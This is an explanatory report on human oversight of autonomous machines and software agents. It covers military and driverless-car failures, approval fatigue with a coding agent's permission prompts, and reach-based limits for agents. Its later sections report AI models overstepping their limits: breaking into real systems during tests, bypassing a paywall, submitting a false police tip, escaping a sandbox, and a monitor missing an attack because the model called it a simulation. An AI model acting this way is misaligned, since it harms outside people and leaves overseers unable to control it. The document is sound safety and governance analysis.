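| Watching with power to stop | Enough between the first sign of trouble and the harm | A live view of the scene | Continuous, even when nothing happens for hours | To interrupt at once |
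| Setting bounds in advance | Hours or days of planning | A forecast of what the machine will meet | Concentrated in the planning | To limit the task or forbid it |

Hepworth and colleagues think people debating human control of military machines assume too much micromanagement. They would have commanders treat machines more like subordinate units, by stating the purpose, setting rules and constraints, and then monitoring progress. This demands less attention, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person who oversees a system as a whole can cover many more decisions but sees harm to individuals late.

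### One minute to recognise a friendly jet

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

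The battery's soldiers had little independent information. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's encrypted identification signal, probably because of a power failure that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

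The operators could have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the jet had been a missile. They followed their rules of engagement, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). In December 2024, an American warship also shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, New Lines Magazine reports. Both aviators ejected safely.

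### An operator who looked away

On 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, with a paid operator in the driver's seat. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator could brake or steer at any moment, and the streetlights gave enough light to see by. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time.

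This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving and looked up about one second before the impact.

The NTSB attributes such lapses to automation complacency. People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, so better automation can lead to worse supervision. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The company had also cut operators from two per car to one about five months before the crash.

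Uber's car relied almost entirely on its operator to prevent a collision. Its sensors detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, partly so that the operator could take over, and the alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The company had also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo builds into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

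A limit based on civilian density would probably not have helped. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road, about one every 22 minutes, and the usual number may be lower. The quiet may even have made the operator's job harder, because so little required her attention.

### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, also published by +972, reports that the officers said they spent as little as 20 seconds approving each target, although they knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

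One officer said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Common Dreams reports that he checked only that the target was a man, for instance by listening to the voice. This would catch the error if a suspect had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. At 50 targets a day, the checks would take about 17 minutes in total, and about five of the people marked would have been marked by mistake.

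The officers could have examined the intelligence behind each identification, but the army did not require it, according to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024). A separate assessment of harm to bystanders still had to follow, but it would not show whether the target was the right man.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender is, but their accounts of supervision are easier to reconcile, because an army can require independent checks and officers with dozens of cases a day can still stop making them. The public evidence doesn't show how often that happened.

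### Approving an agent's requests

Much better data is available for software agents. Claude Code used to ask most users for permission before running commands that might do damage. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

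Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests approval fatigue. Each tester could read the command and had the authority to refuse it, so the failure was mainly due to inattention.

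An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It allowed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A supervisor adds most by catching what the classifier misses, and these testers did even worse on those commands than on the full set.

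The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But its data from real use are consistent with the test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

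Many users had already stopped supervising in this way. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Yet when Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them. Some rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people do read requests when there are few and each one matters.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

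People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time (143 instances) and the other 3.9% of the time (20 instances). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment couldn't test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning, which was the operator's task in Tempe.

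The size of automation bias seems to depend on who does the checking and why. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias gave experts work that suited their skills. This is encouraging for supervision by professionals, and it suggests that Anthropic's experiment may understate how well engineers protect their own systems.

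Experts can also be misled by an AI's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) show that it is also hard to help people judge a system that they know is usually right.

### What crowding does to a supervisor

More people in the environment usually means more situations that need a decision. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones. Over farmland, each drone needs a decision once an hour, so the supervisor has three minutes per decision. Over a city, each needs 30 decisions an hour, so the supervisor has six seconds per decision. Restoring the three minutes would take 30 supervisors. Requests can also arrive together, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

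An alarm is also more likely to be false in crowded airspace, even if the program that raises it is just as accurate there. Suppose a radar program mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and never misses a real missile. If there are 100 friendly flights for every missile, one alarm in 11 is false. If there are 10,000, ten alarms in 11 are false. Soldiers who learned to trust the alarm when there was little air traffic would usually be wrong to trust it in a busy sky.

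Cluttered scenes also make it harder to check the machine's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, reports that researchers have suggested this difficulty may contribute to automation bias. That would be consistent with the labelling experiment.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and possibly dependent on the task. Extra time doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the Americans who killed Zemari Ahmadi's family in Kabul had watched his car for eight hours. A busy scene might keep a supervisor more alert than the road in Tempe did. None of these studies varied the number of people at risk and measured how many errors supervisors caught, so the effect of crowding is still inferred from separate evidence on factors such as time pressure and alertness.

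### When supervisors catch errors

Supervision sometimes worked in Uber's test cars. In an incident before the Tempe crash, a different operator took over when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator swerved and hit a parked car, which was probably much better than a head-on collision.

Even the operator in Tempe responded well to a clear warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that its automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that hard braking within 3.5 seconds of the car first detecting the pedestrian would have stopped it in time. If the car had sounded an alarm at that first detection and the operator had again taken three seconds to respond, she could have avoided the collision.

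But an alarm for every object the software can't classify would sound constantly on a busy street, and operators would learn to ignore it. A useful alarm has to be early and rare, and these aims conflict more as the street gets busier. The classifier in Claude Code is meant to manage this conflict by letting routine actions through and blocking risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible despite the experiment, because an engineer reviewing one important change is in a better position than a tester facing a fifty-first request.

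Human supervisors also need to be monitored. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. These measures address inattention, but they are expensive, and they wouldn't have helped the Patriot crew, who were looking at the screen.

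Limits set in advance are more promising for decisions that fast, if someone fits them to the place. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Planners had also set the Tornado's route home without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Staff could have corrected the criteria and the route before the war, when they had more than a minute to decide.

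## What corresponds to civilian density for a software agent?

The closest equivalent is reach, the number of outside people an agent's action could affect. A wrong email to one supplier has a reach of one, while the same email to a customer list could reach thousands. Reach can replace the headcount in the earlier formula for expected harm, but it is a rougher guide than density is for a drone, because digital mistakes often hit everyone at once and can keep spreading after the agent has stopped.

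Published frameworks for software agents mention several things that matter to outsiders, such as whether anyone can undo an action. But they mostly grade agents by the user's role or the task, and don't set limits by the number of people affected.

### Digital bystanders

Personal agents have made this a practical question. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while its user is away. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

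More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). But not everyone who sets up an account uses it regularly. Internal data from some weeks after the launch, described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed just over 4 million people using Muse in some way each week.

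Suppose someone asks an agent to organise a dinner for 12. The agent reads the guests' messages to find a date, emails them and books a table. If it books three restaurants and cancels none, two of them turn away other customers and end up with empty tables. The user agreed to the agent's terms of service, but the 11 guests and the restaurants did not. They are digital bystanders, people whose data, money, work or services an agent can affect although they never agreed to its use.

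A pedestrian can at least see a driverless car coming. The restaurants may not even know that software made the bookings.

### What to measure

A useful count of a software agent's reach would include the people whose information or services are at stake as well as those the agent contacts. Counting only the people it contacts often gives the wrong number. Suppose an agent has to email one customer an invoice and attaches the whole customer file by mistake. The email has one recipient, but it exposes the details of everyone in the file.

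Reversibility matters because a mistake that someone quickly corrects may do no harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts scheduling a meeting, which an agent can easily move, with emailing people outside the organisation. But undoing an action doesn't always undo the harm. Refunding a mistaken charge doesn't give a customer back the flat they lost because the charge made their rent late. An agent with read-only access to files can't change them, but if it can also send messages, it can leak what it reads, and nobody can undo the leak.

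An action that affects one person can do more harm than an action that affects thousands. Sending 20,000 people the same newsletter twice is a nuisance, while cancelling one patient's operation could be a disaster. A single limit on the number of people affected would restrict the newsletter more than the cancellation. One solution is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, perhaps 1,000 people for a nuisance and zero for a change to medical treatment, though someone would have to decide which actions belong in which group.

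The speed of an action and the chance that someone notices in time are best considered together. If an agent works through a list, the number of people it affects is

N = the smaller of L and v × t

where L is the number of people on the list, v is the number it affects per minute, and t is the number of minutes until someone stops it. Suppose the list has 20,000 names and the agent sends 3,000 emails a minute. It finishes in under seven minutes, so a person who notices after half an hour is too late to help anyone. At 60 emails a minute, the same person would stop it after 1,800. The slower agent would need about five and a half hours for the whole list, which is probably acceptable for a newsletter but not for a fraud warning.

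A software agent's mistakes are harder to notice than a physical machine's crash. If an agent changes a customer's delivery address to the wrong street, nobody may find out until a parcel goes missing months later. The customer will probably notice first but can't switch the agent off, so the company needs a way for outsiders to report problems to someone who can.

Whom to count depends partly on consent. European drone rules don't count people involved in the flight, and a rule for agents could similarly exclude people who chose to deal with one. Osmonbekov reports that Meta and partners including Shopify and Walmart are developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses' agents. A shop that adopted the standard would have agreed to some of the risk, but its customers would not have, and neither would employees whose manager installed an agent without asking them. Consent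 also has limits, since someone who signs up for a newsletter hasn't agreed to have their address leaked.

### One agent in three settings

Suppose a company changes the phone number of its helpdesk and gives an agent the job of replacing the old number. In one task out of 1,000, the agent enters a wrong number or otherwise damages the text. The company could use the agent in three places:

| | Private test copy | Shared code repository | Mailing system |
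|---|---|---|---|
| People within reach | 0 | 40 developers | 20,000 customers |
| Expected number affected per task | 0 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Likely harm | None to outsiders | Lost working time | Customers call the wrong number |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by deleting the copy | Mostly, because the earlier version survives | No, only send a correction |
| Who would notice first? | The user | A developer or an automated test | A customer |

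The expected numbers in the table come from the earlier formula with reach in place of the headcount:

H = N × p

The calculation assumes that p is 1 in 1,000 and that a mistake affects everyone within reach. The agent is equally capable in all three places, but the expected number of people affected is 500 times higher for the mailing system than for the repository.

The company could reasonably let the agent run unattended in the test copy. In the repository, the agent could propose changes for a developer to check before they take effect. For the mailing, a person should approve the finished email, and the company could send it to 100 customers first and wait an hour before sending the rest. If there were an 80% chance that someone would spot a mistake in that hour, the expected number of customers affected would fall from 20 to about 4. This delays the mailing by an hour but doesn't require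 a better agent.

The person who suffers most might not be on the mailing list. If the wrong number belongs to a stranger and 2% of the customers call it, the stranger gets 400 calls. The company's software can count the customers before sending the email, but it can't count a stranger whose number is there only because of a typo.

### Where the formula fails

The average of 20 customers per task is misleading because the agent writes one email and the system copies it to all 20,000 customers. On average, 999 mailings in 1,000 contain no error, and the other one sends every customer the wrong number. If each email had its own separate 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the error, most mailings would contain between about 11 and 29 wrong emails, and the company would soon discover the problem.

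A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. An agent with this error rate has about a 61% chance of completing 500 mailings without a mistake. By then its supervisor would probably have stopped reading the emails carefully.

The formula also assumes that N is fixed, but digital harms can spread by being copied. If the 40 developers are working on a phone app with 50,000 users, the next update could carry the wrong helpdesk number to every user. The expected number affected would then rise from 0.04 to about 50, even though the agent had access only to the repository.

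Forwarding has a similar effect. If each person who receives a message passes it on to an average of m new people, the total number who see it is

N / (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. With m at 0.5, a leaked document that first goes to 20,000 people eventually reaches 40,000. If m is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit, and the document keeps spreading until it runs out of new readers or people lose interest.

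Many users' agents can also make the same mistake. A quarter of 10 million Muse accounts is about 2.5 million people a day. If a confusing page on one shop's website led one in 1,000 of these people's agents to order the wrong $200 item, the shop would have 2,500 unwanted orders, worth $500,000. Limiting each agent's reach would not have prevented this, because each agent affected only one shop. The company running the agents would have to look for the pattern across all of them.

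### Digital versions of physical limits

Most of the tools that armies and regulators use have a digital version, though each can fail in its own way:

| Physical limit | Digital version | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | Systems the agent can never change, such as payroll or backups | The agent reaches the data through another program |
| Approved flight area | A list of permitted accounts, folders and websites | A permitted website contains hidden instructions for the agent |
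| Self-destruct timer on a mine | Access that expires when the task ends | The agent does the damage within seconds |
| Casualty cutoff | A person must approve any email to more than 100 people | The agent splits the job into smaller batches |

An agent could cause the last failure without trying to avoid approval. Mail systems often work better with small batches, so it might send 200 emails to 100 people each and reach all 20,000 customers without anyone's approval. The American caps on risk from rocket launches have the same weakness, because they apply to each launch separately. For email, a daily limit on the total number of recipients would fix this.

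IMDA recommends several of these limits, including access that expires after a set time or session and human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. It prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in the agent's prompt. Withholding the payroll password, for example, keeps an agent out even if it ignores an instruction not to open the payroll. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD confines agents built into other firms' products to those products by default, because the vendors may not have tested how their agents behave across several platforms.

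Software agents differ from physical machines in that their reach depends on a chain of permissions rather than on distance. A drone over a farm has to fly to the city before it can endanger anyone there. An agent may be unable to open another folder on its own computer but able to access a server on another continent almost instantly. Suppose a user gives an agent access to only one email account. If the user's bank, doctor and employer all send password-reset links to that address, the agent could get into those accounts as well.

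Permissions can also change suddenly. An employee might add the agent to a group to let it read one document, without realising that members of the group can email every customer. The number of people the agent could reach would rise from one to 20,000 without anyone being warned. A safety check from the previous week would be out of date, so the software has to check the agent's permissions at the moment it acts.

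A sandbox is meant to be an isolated environment for running software safely, but it may not be isolated. A developer might create one by copying the live system, including the real customers' addresses and a working password for the mail server. A "test" email would then go to 20,000 people. The label "sandbox" is therefore no evidence that an environment's reach is zero. Someone has to confirm that the copy contains only invented data, has no working passwords and can't connect to anything live. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that American agencies urged leading AI developers in October to strengthen sandbox boundaries.

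Digital settings also have some advantages. A mail program can count the recipients exactly before sending anything, which no military planner can do for the people near a target. A company can also rehearse the whole job in a test copy and repeat it with the same data.

### What the published frameworks grade

Feng and colleagues grade agents on five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, so moving an agent from a test copy to a mailing system wouldn't change its level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

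Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that depends partly on the environment. An outside body would certify the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or the environment changed. They also suggest that the top level of autonomy may be justified in a closed environment from which the agent can't affect the outside world.

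This is close to a graded limit, but to get a certificate, the developer only has to show that the agent stays at or below a certain level, not that this level is safe for the people around it. Feng and colleagues don't explain how a certifier should choose between, say, the approver and observer levels for a system with 20,000 customers. Renewal could also be too slow for personal agents, whose users may connect a new app on any day. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a low level on their scale doesn't guarantee that a person is involved.

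Singapore's framework considers both an agent's environment and its task. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA separates sandboxes from internal and external systems, and read access from write access. It lists factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as access to sensitive data, and factors that make one more likely, such as the task's complexity and the agent's autonomy. Each organisation combines the factors itself and decides how much risk to accept.

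IMDA's factors don't include the number of people affected. An email to 20 customers and one to 20,000 would be rated the same on most of them, because both involve an external system and neither is reversible. An organisation could consider the difference when assessing its tolerance for error, but it would have to think of doing so itself.

The framework's most detailed grading comes from Dayos, a Singapore software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

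This is a sensible system that grades by task, but it also shows how hard reversibility is to judge. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible and leaves them to the agent, with a reviewer checking a sample afterwards. If the agent gives an impostor access to an employee's account, an engineer can reset the password again, but that won't undo whatever the impostor has read or sent.

NIST, the American standards institute, has not yet published a comparable scale. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises work on industry standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues the work on identity. This work could eventually help a restaurant find out whose agent made a booking, but it wouldn't determine how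 much the agent may do alone.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's general security controls to AI. (An executive order in September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents, so it sorts agents by how developers build them rather than by where they act. The only outline listed so far is for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and isn't an agent.

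*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the American security agencies NSA and CISA, does mention bystanders. One of its ten voluntary practices is to coordinate with affected parties after an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, not the millions of people who use one to shop. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism seems fair at least for people outside the organisation, because they can't make a company follow a voluntary practice and may not know which company to contact.

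## Have limits on where software agents may act worked?

Developers can seal a software agent in a test environment so that it can affect almost nothing outside, and agents seem to rarely break out of properly sealed environments. Most of the serious incidents made public in 2026 had other causes. Some supposedly isolated environments were connected to the internet, and some developers deliberately gave agents access to live websites. Developers were also slow to notice the incidents. Philadelphia's police and an Australian government agency each heard from the developer almost 12 weeks after an agent had misused one of their websites.

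### How developers confine agents

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after several of its models had broken into other people's systems. According to the document, cybersecurity tests now run by default in a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators have to check this configuration before every evaluation.

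They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should check that the task can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish. During the test, a monitor given a description of which actions are in scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model goes out of scope.

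These practices are for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Ordinary customers' agents often need web access to be useful, so their limits are looser. Saxton (2026) explains in *The limits of Claude's web access* that Claude Code checks a site's name against a blocklist kept by Anthropic before it reads a page. A blocklist leaves open any site that nobody thought to list, which a list of permitted sites would block. In Saxton's small, informal tests, the check refused the BBC and Reddit, where reading a page seems unlikely to endanger anyone. The check uses only the site's name, so it can't distinguish a harmless page from a sensitive one on the same site.

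Website owners can also limit where agents act by blocking them, but this only works on agents that identify themselves. CNN's site, for example, returned an error to Claude but answered an ordinary request.

Developers mostly rely on approval for purchases and deletions, either by the user, as with OpenAI's Dots, or by a classifier, as with Claude Code. Read-only access is stricter, because the agent can't change a file even if a tired user approves every request. But these limits cover only the accounts and tools that someone has given the agent, not systems it breaks into.

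### Tests that were online by mistake

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. It did have access because, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online.

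Anthropic reported in September that four of its models had broken into outsiders' systems. Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The other two were an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

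The people running these tests had misclassified the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* correctly stresses that no model had decided to break out. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

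The wrong label probably made things worse. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Troops in Vietnam made a similar mistake when they treated everyone left in a free-fire zone as an enemy. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left the connection open.

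Anthropic was also slow to detect the incidents. The earliest of the four happened in January, and the company found it in August. It admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

Sealed environments can fail too. OpenAI disclosed that its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no such escape, although its models had exploited various configuration errors inside the sandbox.

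### Tests that were online on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The evaluators knew the environment was online, so this was not a case of misclassification. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard.

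On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public form on an ordinary website. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

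This was also a misclassification, because the company was using live public websites for practice. Filling in a form does little harm on most pages, but if one page in 10,000 has a form as sensitive as this one, an agent that practises on 100,000 random pages will come across about ten such forms. The spam marking that stopped this tip was a protection on the investigators' side, not Anthropic's.

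On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action. Models had run commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data, and got around limits on their own web-reading tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

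In one case, which arose in everyday work rather than a test, the access control on someone else's data failed to stop Claude. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude took Georgia vote totals, which are normally sold for a fee, without authorisation. It did not access or change any voter registration records.

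*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent a repeat of the Philadelphia tip, but it would not have prevented the Georgia case. The cutoff also makes it harder to learn how agents behave on the live web, where customers will use them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, they first wrote that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, the result is weak evidence about what they would do on a real network.

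### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released:

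| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions" of past runs, so no live monitor seems to have caught it. The company then waited about four weeks to tell the agency, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The government was responsible for part of the nine days that then passed before the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

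The portal's boundary failed, but OpenAI had also let an agent without its usual safeguards reach outside systems. The task required only reading, yet the agent created a small test file on the server. Read-only passwords would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't use a password to get in.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent viewed patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. If the agent did none of these things, the direct harm was small. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported in September that agents might also have compromised three other Australian government systems.

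### How rare are these incidents?

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. The resulting rate depends heavily on which runs one counts:

| Runs counted | Total | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
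| All transcripts in Anthropic's search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| The British test with internet access | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The first rate is reassuring mainly because so few of these agents had a connection, and an agent that can't reach anyone gives little evidence of how it would behave if it could. The second has a similar weakness, since a web address in a transcript counted as a sign of access even if the agent was offline. Both rates leave out milder cases. The British rate is the most relevant to an agent that is actually online, but it comes from a single hacking exercise with the safeguards switched off. With only 43 runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

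Figures for more ordinary use are scarce. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, says monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. That rate is low, but at a million responses a day it could still mean up to 100 cases.

Anthropic calls the four hacking incidents serious, but says that the cases it disclosed on 9 October had "minimal real-world impact". The police's account of the Philadelphia tip supports this. In the other cases, the developers are judging their own conduct, and some of the outcomes were lucky. For example, the internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the replays. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

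Newer safeguards might have stopped most of the attacks. Anthropic tested the classifier from Claude Code on the first three incidents it disclosed, and the classifier would have blocked two. The company's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitor also treated the incident as one. Anthropic already knew about these attacks when it ran the tests, so the safeguards may do worse on new ones.

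### How governments responded

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic's October disclosures.

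According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because of an exemption for research.

The exemption covers testing before release, but not testing "in real world conditions". The dispute may therefore depend on whether a test that reaches the internet by accident counts as real-world testing. The developer meant the test to stay in the laboratory, but Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. If only intention counted, a developer that never checked whether its test could reach the internet would be better protected than one that knowingly tested online.

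### Counting what an agent can reach

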